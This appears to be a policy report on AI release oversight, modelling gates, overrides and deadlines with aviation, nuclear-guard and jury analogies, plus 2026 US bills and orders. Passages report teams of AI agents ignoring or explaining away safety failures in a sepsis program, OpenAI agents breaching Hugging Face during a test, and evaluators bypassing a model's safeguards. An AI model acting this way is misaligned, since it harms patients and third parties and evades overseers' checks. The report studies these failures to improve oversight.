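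The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. A company can have good reasons to punish careless handling of secrets, and an employee can follow the rules and still lose the company's trust. For outside reviewers, the effect on the remaining staff may matter more than the company's motive. Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to third parties. If that fear is widespread, METR, Apollo and any government tester will all lose the same information, and their reports may agree because none of them heard about the problems.

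The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to end its work with METR. That has not happened, and METR was among the four organisations that signed agreements with OpenAI in November. Korbak has asked for clear rules on what employees may tell an auditor, which would protect both the company's secrets and the auditor's access.

### Deference: the Boeing 737 MAX

A gate can also fail by accepting another gate's conclusion without checking it, as aviation regulators did with the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of these aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a flight-control program called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high.

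The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the aircraft in March 2017. It does not have enough staff to check every part of a new airliner, so it authorises the manufacturer's employees to make many of the findings on its behalf. During the project the FAA delegated most of the certification plans to Boeing, and its own engineers had little involvement in assessing MCAS. During flight testing Boeing made MCAS far more powerful, allowing it to move the horizontal tail by up to 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6. Some FAA staff who needed to know about this change did not learn of it.

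A panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities reported in October 2019 that information about MCAS had reached the FAA in fragments, through groups that had little contact with each other. The FAA therefore knew too little about the program to judge independently whether Boeing's work on it was adequate. The FAA also delegated work to authorised Boeing employees, which put them in a difficult position. A US House committee found that 39% of those who responded to a 2016 company survey had perceived undue pressure.

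Boeing also withheld information. In a 2021 agreement with US prosecutors, the company admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that decides what training pilots need. A jury later acquitted the one pilot prosecutors charged. So the failure came partly from misplaced trust and partly from bad evidence that would have misled a more attentive regulator too.

Foreign regulators then approved the aircraft, relying largely on the FAA's work. The European Union's regulator, EASA, did so within weeks. Under its agreement with the United States, it examined selected topics itself and accepted the FAA's findings on the rest. The approvals from many countries therefore involved few separate examinations of MCAS. Much of the evidence behind them originally came from Boeing, including the assumption that pilots would recognise and correct a false activation within seconds.

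In the invented example, deference does more damage than shared error. If B and C accept every approval from A without looking, the chain's false-approval rate is 0.50, the rate of its weakest gate. If each of them independently does so half the time and reviews properly otherwise, the rate is

0.50 × 0.60 × 0.55 = 0.165,

which is already worse than C working alone. If B and C deferred to A's work, a developer would have to convince only A, although on paper all three must approve. Deferring to C would hold the rate at 0.10.

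Regulators stopped deferring after the second crash. China and the European Union grounded the aircraft before the FAA did. EASA then reviewed the flight controls itself, sent its own pilots to test the modified aircraft, and allowed it to fly again in January 2021, two months after the FAA. Its conclusions differed slightly from the FAA's. For example, it explicitly allowed pilots to silence a false stall warning that might distract them. In December 2020 the US Congress passed a law that requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information about their designs, gives the FAA a say in which company employees act on the agency's behalf, and penalises managers who pressure those employees.

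EASA did its thorough review after two crashes, when everyone knew where to look, so an independent review in 2017 might still have missed the fault. Deference is also defensible, since repeating every test of every aircraft in dozens of countries would be wasteful, and airline travel became very safe under this system. Deference is most dangerous when the later reviewer doesn't know how much the earlier one examined. An AI institute that accepts a developer's test results, or a small country that accepts the institute's, would also need to know how much the earlier tests covered.

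### Why a reviewer might try less hard

A reviewer who doesn't defer to anyone's verdict may still put in less work because others will also check the system. *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (Sagan, 2004) makes this argument about guards at nuclear facilities. Many American experts wanted more guards after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and Sagan warned that adding them could reduce security.

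*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) sets out Sagan's three reasons why adding guards can backfire. An extra guard may work for the attackers, just as an extra aircraft engine may catch fire and destroy the aircraft. Guards may also shirk because they assume a colleague will act, and managers who feel well protected may take on more dangerous work. The equivalents for AI would be an extra evaluator who leaks a model or its secrets, a reviewer who skips a tedious test, and a developer who submits riskier models because others will check them.

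The strength of the argument depends on how much people shirk. Matthew Bunn of Harvard examined Sagan's numbers in a reply. In Sagan's example, one guard stops an attack with probability 75%, and each additional guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, considered it more plausible that each new guard reduces everyone's effectiveness by a fixed percentage of its current level. The guards resemble a chain in which every gate must approve, because one alert guard is enough to stop the attacker. If they otherwise act independently, the chance that an attacker gets past all of them is:

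| Guards | Each new guard costs the others 15 points | Each new guard costs the others 15% | Each new guard costs the others 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 16% | 13% | 8% |
| 3 | 17% | 10% | 3% |
| 4 | 24% | 8% | 2% |
| 5 | 44% | 8% | 1% |
| 6 | 100% | 9% | 0.5% |

With Sagan's assumption, a third guard makes things slightly worse and six guards are useless. With a 15% reduction, adding guards stops helping at about five, and with a 5% reduction, each new guard in the table still helps.

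Bunn also gave reasons why more guards might make each guard better. A small force that expects to lose may run away, while a larger one may stand and fight. A larger force can also assign two people to every critical task, so that no traitor can cause a disaster alone. But Bunn also raised two problems that Sagan had not mentioned. Longer shifts could tire the existing guards, and rushed hiring could bring in poorly vetted or poorly trained ones. Bunn recommended measuring these effects in mock attacks, since no one can work out from theory which are stronger. AI reviewers might respond in similar ways. For example, a lone evaluator may hesitate to challenge a large company but gain confidence from a second evaluator with the same concern.

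Ghaffarzadegan tested Sagan's three mechanisms in a computer simulation in which managers keep hiring guards until security reaches a target. With shirking alone, security reached the target, but managers wasted money because they needed many more guards. With infiltration, security rose at first but fell before reaching the target, because managers could no longer supervise the growing force. Shirking made this decline steeper. Taking on more dangerous work did not cause a decline by itself, but it left the facilities with no margin.

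The simulation used invented values, and its result for shirking depends on one of them. Ghaffarzadegan assumed that a guard's effectiveness never falls below 55%, whereas in Sagan's version it can fall to zero. For AI gates, this suggests that a required minimum of work, such as a fixed set of tests that every evaluator must run itself, could prevent a collapse even if evaluators do nothing more.

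#### Diffusion of responsibility in teams of AI agents

Recent experimental evidence suggests a similar effect among AI agents. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same jobs to a single Claude model and to a team of nine copies, one project manager and eight programmers. One job was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost below $1,000. It could not do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and saving money.

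Teams of agents chose less safety than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two.

The remedies that failed are the most relevant ones for safety gates. Srinivasan and colleagues had a reviewer approve each programmer's work before the team could use it. They tried separate reviewers, peer review and review by the manager, and they also told reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system. None of this reliably closed the gap, and neither did telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for safety. Appointing one programmer as safety lead, with the power to change any file, worked better. The most reliable remedy combined this lead with a written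 safety specification from the manager.

To find out why, Srinivasan and colleagues had another Claude model read the transcripts. Agents in teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program and notice that it missed sick patients. When they did notice, they were more likely to ignore the problem, explain it away or leave it to someone else. Averaged over the models, single agents did 24 points better than teams, but only 4 points better among runs in which agents behaved alike in these respects.

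This is fairly good evidence that diffusion of responsibility caused much of the gap in the sepsis task. It is weakened by the fact that the model that read the transcripts knew how each run had turned out, which may have influenced its judgement. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the same behaviour consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models. All the models came from Anthropic.

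The agents were also building a product, whereas safety gates are applied to a finished one. The agents had a reasonable excuse for keeping to their own modules, because developers train them to follow instructions, but evaluators who are each assigned to test for one danger have the same excuse. The experiment suggests that adding reviewers with narrow assignments may help less than giving one reviewer responsibility for the whole system and the power to act on it.

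### Voting when everyone else must approve

Reviewers can weaken a chain of gates even when they are neither lazy nor too trusting. Suppose gates A and B have approved a system, but the test at gate C indicates that it is dangerous. If one candidate in ten is dangerous and the gates' errors are independent, the two approvals have raised the odds that the system is safe from 9:1 to 77:1. C's bad result lowers them to about 17:1. A reviewer at C who weighs all the evidence and considers a false approval ten times as harmful as a false rejection would approve the system despite the failed test.

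In *Convicting the Innocent* (1998), the game theorists Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer showed that jurors can defer to one another even when nobody knows how the others have voted. If a jury must be unanimous to convict, a juror's vote changes the outcome only when all the others vote to convict, so a juror who wants the right outcome should vote as if they all have. If the others vote according to what they have seen, their votes to convict are strong evidence of guilt, which may outweigh the juror's private doubts. But if every juror reasoned like this and voted to convict, the votes would carry no information, and jurors would have no reason to set their doubts aside. In equilibrium, jurors with doubts therefore vote to convict only some of the time.

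The same reasoning applies to reviewers who must all approve a release. In this example, each reviewer is wrong 20% of the time about both safe and dangerous systems, half of the candidates are dangerous, and every reviewer considers a false approval five times as bad as a false rejection. The table compares reviewers who vote as their own tests indicate with reviewers who vote strategically, as in Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model.

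| Reviewers | False approvals, by own test | False approvals, strategic | False rejections, by own test | False rejections, strategic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8% | 0.8% | 49% | 49% |
| 6 | 0.006% | 1.2% | 74% | 57% |
| 12 | less than 0.001% | 1.5% | 93% | 60% |

With three reviewers, none has reason to discount their own test result, because the other two approvals are not strong enough evidence to outweigh it. With six, a reviewer whose test indicates danger still approves about 35% of the time; with twelve, this rises to about 63%. Going from three reviewers to twelve nearly doubles the false approvals and stops more safe systems. The strategic reviewers' leniency is still reasonable, because it partly corrects a rule that is too strict for such a large group. If all twelve followed their own tests, they would stop 93% of safe systems.

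The usual reply is that juries talk before they vote. Peter Coughlan pointed out in 2000 that jurors who want roughly the same outcome have good reason to reveal their doubts in a preliminary vote, which lets everyone base the final vote on all the evidence. Experiments support much of this. Serena Guarnaschelli, Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey (2000) found that many participants did vote against their own information under unanimity, but larger groups convicted fewer innocent defendants than smaller ones, contrary to the theory of strategic voting. When Jacob Goeree and Leeat Yariv (2011) let participants talk first, most were truthful and the voting rule made much less difference.

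Professional reviewers may also have reasons that jurors don't have for sticking to their own findings. An institute that publishes its results would look bad if it approved a model that had failed the institute's test. When a gate has a fixed pass mark, reviewers' private doubts can have little effect on its decision.

When reviewers discuss a model, those who hear a confident colleague first may stop thinking independently. Blind review, in which each reviewer records a judgement before seeing the others', can limit this. Discussion works best among people who want the same thing. A company reviewer who hopes to release a model on time may describe a worrying result as minor, and a government reviewer who expects this may overstate the risk.

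## Who can block a release, and who can overrule the block

Even a careful and independent reviewer cannot stop a risky release if someone else can overrule the rejection. In the earlier example, a developer that overruled half of gate C's correct rejections raised C's effective false-approval rate from 0.10 to 0.55. That is higher than A's 0.50, so C goes from the strictest gate to the weakest, although its tests are as good as before. For any gate with a false-approval rate *a*, the effective rate is *a* + (1 − *a*)*o*, where *o* is the share of its correct rejections that someone overrules. Overruling the same share raises the rate more for a strict gate, because it correctly rejects more systems. Overruling half adds 45 percentage points to C's rate but would add only 25 to A's.

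One person with power over the whole chain can do more damage. Suppose an executive can release a system whichever gate rejected it, and does so after 20% of rejections. The chain's rate rises from 0.01 to

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.20 = 0.208,

or about 21%. Better gates hardly help, since the rate would still be 20% if all three were perfect. If three different people each controlled one gate and independently overruled 20% of its rejections, the rate would be only about 6%, because a system that several gates had rejected would need several overrides.

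Overrides also release safe systems that were wrongly rejected. With 1,000 candidates, 100 of them dangerous, the chain rejects 99 dangerous systems and 284 safe ones. An executive who overrules a fifth of these rejections at random releases about 20 of the dangerous systems and 57 of the safe ones. A better-informed executive might overrule 30% of the mistaken rejections and only 2% of the correct ones, releasing about 85 safe systems and two dangerous ones. Those overrides would be worthwhile unless a dangerous release does more than about 40 times the harm of a false rejection. The case for an override therefore depends on whether the person who holds it has more information than the gates use, or only more to gain from a release.

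These override rates are invented, and developers do not routinely publish real ones. An average rate could also mislead, because leaders will be most tempted to overrule a rejection of their most capable model, which may be both the most profitable and the most dangerous.

### Ways around a reviewer

A review is binding if the release cannot go ahead over the reviewers' objection, and advisory if someone else can overrule them. Advice can still influence the decision. The FDA asks committees of outside experts to vote on difficult drugs, but it makes the decision itself. Audrey Zhang, Jason Schwartz and Joseph Ross found in 2019 that the agency had gone against 22% of these votes between 2008 and 2015. In about three-quarters of those cases, the agency was more restrictive than its advisers.

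The FDA does not sell the drugs it reviews, though. An AI developer sells its own systems, so when it overrules its advisers, it will more often do so to release something. The White House accord of September 2026 also relies on non-binding advice. Sanger (2026), in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, reports that the companies agreed to embed outside experts who can blow the whistle when something goes wrong. These experts cannot block a release, but their warnings may embarrass a company into delaying it.

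An executive override can also hide an objection from the people who make later decisions. In January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised against launching *Challenger* in cold weather because the rubber seals might fail. NASA managers challenged the advice, Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers, and the company recommended a launch. The senior NASA officials who made the final decision had not heard about the engineers' objection, so they could not consider it. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven people aboard.

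An exempt system passes a gate with probability 1, without anyone having to overrule a block. If a quarter of dangerous systems are exempt from C's review and C passes 10% of the rest, its effective pass rate for dangerous systems is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.10, or about 0.33.

It is hard to write an exemption that doesn't let the wrong cases through, as the AI Kill Switch Act illustrates. Two members of Congress introduced the bill, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain incidents, in July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. But according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers only systems offered to third parties, and only incidents outside structured testing. The Hugging Face breach began inside a test of a model that OpenAI had not released. The bill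 also exempts operators that earned less than $500 million from the system in the previous year, so a new company with a dangerous first model might be exempt.

### The GPT-4 test in India

A developer or its business partner can also release a system before the review takes place. In late 2022, Microsoft tested a new version of its Bing search engine on some users in India. Some of the results came from an early version of GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. The two companies' joint Deployment Safety Board was supposed to review such uses beforehand, but it had not reviewed this one.

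Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described the episode to the *New York Times* in 2024. Microsoft first denied that the test had involved GPT-4. It then confirmed that a small test had used an early version without prior review, and said the board had approved it later. According to the journalist Keach Hagey, OpenAI's independent directors found out only because an employee stopped one of them after a six-hour board meeting in which nobody had mentioned the test.

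The test caused no known serious harm, but the safety check failed completely. Even excellent judgement by the joint board would have made no difference, because Microsoft could reach the public without asking it. The later approval could not undo the exposure, and by then the board was judging something its own parent companies had already done.

OpenAI has since put its decision process in writing and given a committee of its board the power to stop a release. California's S.B. 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. A company can therefore break the law by skipping an internal review that its framework promises. But the fine is small for a company of OpenAI's size, and the law doesn't treat access to a model as deployment if it is given mainly to develop or evaluate the model.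 A company might argue that this exception covers a small trial like the one in India.

### Who decides at the developers

The safety frameworks of the five best-known American developers differ in how clearly they specify who makes the final decision on a release. The date of each framework matters because all five companies revise them, and Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026.

| Developer and version | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can reverse the decision |
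|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Staff who report on the model's abilities and safeguards | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | No separate veto, but they inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before release |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | The Safety Advisory Group | The chief executive or a delegate | The board, through its Safety and Security Committee |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Staff who write the response plan | Corporate councils, such as the AGI Safety Council | Nobody named |
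| Meta, February 2025 | Research, product and other reviewers | A leadership team | Nobody named |
| xAI, August 2025 | "Risk owners" for particular dangers | Not specified | Not specified |

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, a team of employees from different departments, can recommend against a release, but the chief executive may accept the remaining risk and overrule it. The board committee can halt a release. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of Delaware and California secured a commitment that the committee could do this even if the framework's thresholds allowed the release. The committee can only use that power if it learns about a problem in time, and in 2022 OpenAI's directors did not learn about one in time.

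Anthropic's 2025 policy requires the chief executive and an officer who works for the chief executive to agree to a release. Requiring two people is better than requiring one, but the officer may find it hard to oppose a release that the chief executive supports. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's directors, hear about the decision before it takes effect and could object, but the policy does not require their consent.

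Google DeepMind's councils seem closer to having binding power to block a release, since they must approve the plan for handling a model that comes close to a dangerous level of ability. But their members are part of the company that wants to release the model, and the framework doesn't specify which council decides a given case. Meta's leadership team can demand more tests or safeguards, but it also decides when they are good enough. xAI's framework doesn't make clear whom a worried employee would have to convince.

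Leaders can also change the rule instead of overruling the reviewer. In May 2025, about a week before it released Claude Opus 4 under stricter precautions, Anthropic narrowed the security standard for those precautions so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. The company had reasons for the change and published it, but the model still had to meet a weaker standard than the one the company first promised.

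Under the White House accord, the board committee that receives the auditors' reports must also make sure the company deals with the problems the auditors find. A committee that took this seriously could delay a release. But as National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out, the accord sets no penalties and puts no federal agency in charge of checking compliance.

### When the reviewer runs out of time

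A binding review needs a rule for what happens if the reviewer doesn't finish. Suppose a reviewer like C can complete 10 reviews a month and receives 15 systems. If the other five may go on sale when time runs out, C's effective false-approval rate is

1/3 + 2/3 × 0.10 = 0.40.

If they must wait instead, the rate stays at 0.10, but a third of the safe systems are also delayed. The default therefore affects whether an overworked reviewer lets more risky systems through or delays safe ones.

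The rate of 0.40 is based on the assumption that reviews of safe and dangerous systems are equally likely to run out of time. Reviewers will probably need longest for models that behave strangely or have abilities nobody has tested before, so most of the missed deadlines may involve dangerous systems. Developers can make this worse by answering questions slowly, unless the clock stops while the reviewer waits.

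OpenAI proposed approval by default in a blueprint for federal law in June 2026. Once the American testing centre, then called CAISI, had enough staff and expertise, the most capable models would have to undergo its evaluation before release. The centre could recommend safeguards but could not block a release. If it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, argues that an evaluator without a veto does not really control release, and that the deadline rule makes the review weakest when the centre is busiest.

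Both criticisms hold, but the blueprint would still make developers publish the centre's findings and their response, and a chief executive might hesitate to release a model under a public warning. Publicity works poorly against the worst dangers, such as a pandemic, because showing afterwards that the warning was right doesn't undo the harm. Khan suggests giving a late reviewer a limited extension instead of automatically allowing the release.

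According to MeriTalk, the American AI Security Act would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to certain models before their first release and after major changes. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the bill in November. The agency would have 30 days, with a possible extension of another 30, to look for abilities that could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Developers would generally have to follow its recommendations before release, but they could go ahead if the government missed its deadline.

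Default approval is common in other fields. An American drug company may begin testing a new drug on people 30 days after it submits its plan to the FDA, unless the agency objects. This works tolerably well because a first trial involves few people and the FDA can halt it later. Default approval is a much worse fit for releasing a model's weights to the public, because nobody can withdraw them afterward.

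Deadlines can also weaken a review that does finish. The FDA has target dates for deciding on new drugs, although a drug is not automatically approved if the agency misses one. Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in 2008 that drugs approved just before these dates were more likely than others to have safety problems later. FDA economists disputed the data, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The finding fits the idea that reviewers under time pressure settle their remaining doubts in favour of approval.

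Money is one remedy, because the default would rarely matter if the testing centre had enough staff to finish every review. Khan notes that a House draft from June 2026 implied about $100 million a year for the centre, and expects paying experts to be a tighter constraint than computing power.

### The executive order of June 2026

The federal government has no general legal power to approve AI models before release. President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, sets up a voluntary process instead. The NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified benchmark of their hacking abilities. Developers can then give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance.

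An earlier draft asked for 90 days, and Tom's Hardware reports that Trump walked away from it the month before. David Sacks, a former White House adviser, defended the shorter period, saying developers could fit it in alongside their other preparations without delaying a release. Sacks also said the process was meant for models with a big jump in hacking ability, not for every new version, according to Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026).

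Thirty calendar days contain about 21 working days, just enough for one evaluation under the 20-day standard that several outside evaluators use, provided the government gets access on the first day and needs no second round. Because the order sets the period at "up to" 30 days, a developer could offer much less and still take part. A model that was dangerous only because of its knowledge of biology might never qualify, since the benchmark measures hacking.

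The order sets up an advisory review with a large exemption, but in practice the government has had more power than the order gives it. RANE (2026) reports that on 26 June OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited group of organisations vetted by the government. OpenAI added that this kind of process should not become the long-term default. The administration had already made Anthropic withdraw public access to Claude Fable 5.

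In *What Should Be Done* (2026), the Foundation for American Innovation argued from these two cases that the order had created a licensing system in all but name. The Center for American Progress, a think tank with very different politics, came to the same conclusion in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

An open attempt to require government permission for releases would probably fail in court. Just Security, a legal journal, points out that the administration would need an existing statute, which the order does not cite, or a new one from Congress. But a court can help only a company that sues. A developer that wants government contracts and good relations with its regulators may give in to a request it could have defeated, so the government's power to block a release depends on how much the developer fears it at the time.

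Outsiders cannot check how well this review works. The administration finished the detailed framework by early August but did not publish it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that neither the government nor the companies have to release the results of a review, or even say that one took place. OpenAI chose to disclose that it had submitted its Astra model. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, wrote in October that it was still unclear which models the framework covers and whether it stops developers from sharing them with foreign governments. If it does, the framework could prevent a British review of the same models.

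### Bills that would create a veto

In June, the main House draft on frontier AI gave no agency a veto. The draft relied on audits by private firms after training, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that by December the three leading bills all gave the government power to block dangerous models, though none of them is law.

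| Proposal | Who examines | Who could stop a release |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order of June 2026 | Federal agencies, if the developer agrees | Only the developer, under the order itself |
| OpenAI's blueprint | The federal testing centre | Only the developer |
| American AI Security Act | The NSA | The government, until its deadline passes |
| FRONTIER Act | Licensed private organisations | The government |
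| MONITOR Act | Licensed private organisations | The government, by withholding approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | The Commerce Secretary |

The FRONTIER Act requires the least of developers before a release. The July 2026 version would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", and companies that disobeyed could face civil or criminal penalties, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The text published by Rep. Lori Trahan's office defines catastrophic risk partly by whether a model would materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people.

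This emergency measure could work well against a danger that somebody has already recognised, but it would miss much more as a routine check on releases. The private organisations in the July text assess a company's safety framework, governance and handling of risks, so a company might pass and then release a model that nobody outside had tested. Trahan has since revised the bill without its Republican co-author. Hashim and colleagues say the new version still sets no binding federal safety standards.

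Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. An emergency power, by contrast, lets the developer proceed until an official orders it to stop. The difference matters most when the evidence is unclear, because an official who is unsure whether a model is dangerous will probably not issue an emergency order, and may not approve the release either.

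Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models both before internal use and before release. This would close the common exemption for models that a company keeps to itself. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

Timing is the bill's main weakness, according to Hashim and colleagues. The secretary would get the power to issue emergency orders almost at once, but most other measures would take effect only after 18 months. By comparison, OpenAI went from GPT-5.6 to GPT-6.2 in about five months of 2026. During those 18 months, the secretary could probably halt a model before the government had finished the standards for judging it, which would prolong the uncertainty that developers already complain about.

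Developers have been inconsistent about how much power the government should have. Khan reports that in June, eight days after OpenAI's blueprint, Anthropic proposed a testing system modelled on aviation, in which the government could block or reverse a deployment. In October *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) considers the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues that it might make it legally harder than it is now to prevent a dangerous release.

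Trump could veto any of these bills. He prefers what he calls "self-policing", according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Congress can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) count at least 259 Democrats in the next House and 56 in the next Senate. If every member voted, Democrats alone would be about 31 votes short in the House and 11 in the Senate. The bills also lapse when the new Congress begins in January, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

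### The case against a government veto

The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, warns that an administration able to block a developer's revenue could extract concessions in return for permission to release a model. These concessions might serve the public at first but later restrict what models may say. The institute cites China, where the state decides which AI products people may use and what those products may tell them.

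This objection is serious, and the pressure on OpenAI in June makes it more than theoretical. But it mostly concerns false rejections. If the developer keeps its own veto and uses it as carefully as before, a politically motivated refusal cannot lead to the release of an additional dangerous system. A politically motivated approval would be a bigger safety problem if developers or foreign regulators took it as proof that a model was safe. The president can dismiss the Commerce Secretary at will, so a president who wanted a quick release could also overrule the government's evaluators.

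Unclear standards are easier to misuse for political purposes, and they make it harder for companies to comply in good faith. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, describes the action against Fable as an improvised evaluation and contrasts it with a system in which a company knows the requirements beforehand. Axios' *AI+ Government* calls the series of interventions a "shadow AI policy".

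Some of a test should stay secret, because a developer that knows the questions can train its model to pass them. That reason doesn't apply to the pass mark. The government could announce how much help with a cyberattack it would tolerate from a model, and keep only the practice targets confidential. It could also give written reasons for each refusal, which would let the developer fix the fault and let a court check whether officials had applied their own rule.

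The third complaint is about delay. RANE expects limits on the release and export of American models to slow innovation and help Chinese competitors. A review that runs alongside the developer's own tests may add almost no delay, which was Sacks's argument for 30 days, but a queue at an understaffed agency could add more. Delay can also reduce safety, because it keeps defenders from using a model that finds software flaws. The June order partly addresses this by letting the government and the developer choose partners who get early access.

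### The case against leaving it to developers

Companies in other industries rarely make this decision alone. Sanger points out that drug companies cannot approve their own drugs and Boeing cannot certify its own aircraft, while AI companies need more government approvals for a data centre than for the models they build in it. The Boeing comparison is imperfect, since Boeing's employees did much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. But the FAA could still refuse approval, and it kept the aircraft grounded for 20 months.

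The economic argument applies even to careful developers. Suppose that releasing a model now instead of later is worth 1 unit, both to the developer and to society as a whole. In a disaster, the developer would lose 10 units and society would lose 100. On average, the developer gains from the release if the chance of disaster is below 10%, but society gains only if it is below 1%. If the chance is between 1% and 10%, a well-informed, rational executive who considers only the developer's interests would overrule a safety team that was right to block the release.

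Competition puts pressure on developers to release, because a company that waits may lose customers to one that doesn't. In MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*, Schiff calls this a collective action problem and argues that voluntary limits will not last if careful companies fall behind.

Liability could narrow the gap by making developers pay for more of the harm. The SAFE AI Act would hold them liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. But a company cannot pay more than it is worth, and compensation cannot help the people a disaster kills.

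Developers have one strong argument, which is that they know their models best. Khan accepts that the companies have much of the expertise needed to evaluate frontier models and that the government would have to acquire it. Nat Purser, of a research institute that favours mandatory audits, told AP that more powerful models are also becoming harder to oversee. Government evaluators would face that difficulty too.

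The developer's better understanding of its model is a reason to keep its veto, but a weak reason to make that veto the only one. A government evaluator who understands the model less well may catch only a few of the dangers that the developer missed or decided to accept. Catching those few still improves safety if either side can block a release and neither can overrule the other's block, though the second veto also leads to more false rejections.

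Developers would then need a way to challenge a mistaken refusal. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) promises "due process" along with strong government oversight. An appeal is a kind of override, so the same formula applies. If judges reversed 10% of C's correct rejections, its false-approval rate would rise from 0.10 to 0.19. Judges would make fewer such mistakes if they saw the test results and heard from the evaluators instead of seeing only the company's complaint.

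## Stopping an AI system after release

A mistaken approval does less damage if someone can undo it. Most leading AI models run on computers that the developer or a cloud company controls, and users reach them over the internet without holding a copy, so the company can switch them off. Withdrawal therefore serves as a further safety check, made while people are using the system.

Suppose monitoring catches 60% of wrongly released systems before they do serious harm. The other 40% get past this gate as well, so a chain with a false-approval rate of 0.01 leaves

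0.01 × 0.40 = 0.004.

To stop an AI system after release, someone has to detect the danger, someone with the authority to stop the system has to decide to do so, they have to act fast enough, and it must still be possible to switch the system off. If the chances of these steps are 80%, 90%, 85% and 98%, each assuming that the earlier steps succeeded, then all four succeed about 60% of the time. The overall chance can never be higher than that of the least likely step, so within this check the weakest step does set the limit.

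Withdrawal has an advantage over another test before release because users try things that no tester thought of, so monitoring may reveal dangers that all the earlier gates missed for the same reason. In the earlier example where the gates often failed together, extra gates did little to lower the chain's rate of 0.037, but monitoring that caught 60% of what got through would lower it to about 0.015. The advantage disappears if reviewers relax because they expect that a bad system can be withdrawn later. If that raised the first chain's rate from 0.01 to 0.025, the same monitoring would only bring it back to 0.01.

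The withdrawal gate also stops some safe systems, and good checks before release make these mistakes a larger share of all withdrawals. From 1,000 candidates, the invented chain releases one dangerous system and about 616 safe ones. If the withdrawal gate wrongly stops 1% of the safe ones, it withdraws about six safe systems and, on average, 0.6 dangerous ones, so about nine withdrawals in ten are mistakes. If A were the only gate before release, 22% of withdrawals would be mistakes. The higher error rate may still be acceptable if leaving a dangerous system in use is more than about ten times as harmful as withdrawing a safe one.

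### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government caused a developer to withdraw a model from general use for the first time. Anthropic offered one model in two versions, as it did with the later 5.2 release. Mythos 5, with its cyber safeguards lifted, was for a small group of organisations that defend important software, and Fable 5 was for everyone else. Fable's filters are separate AI systems called classifiers.

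Before Fable's launch, Anthropic's own teams, the US government, the British AI Security Institute and several private organisations spent thousands of hours in total trying to get around its safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). None found a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden behaviour. But SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* reports that the British institute got past some of the safeguards within hours and extended its method over about two days.

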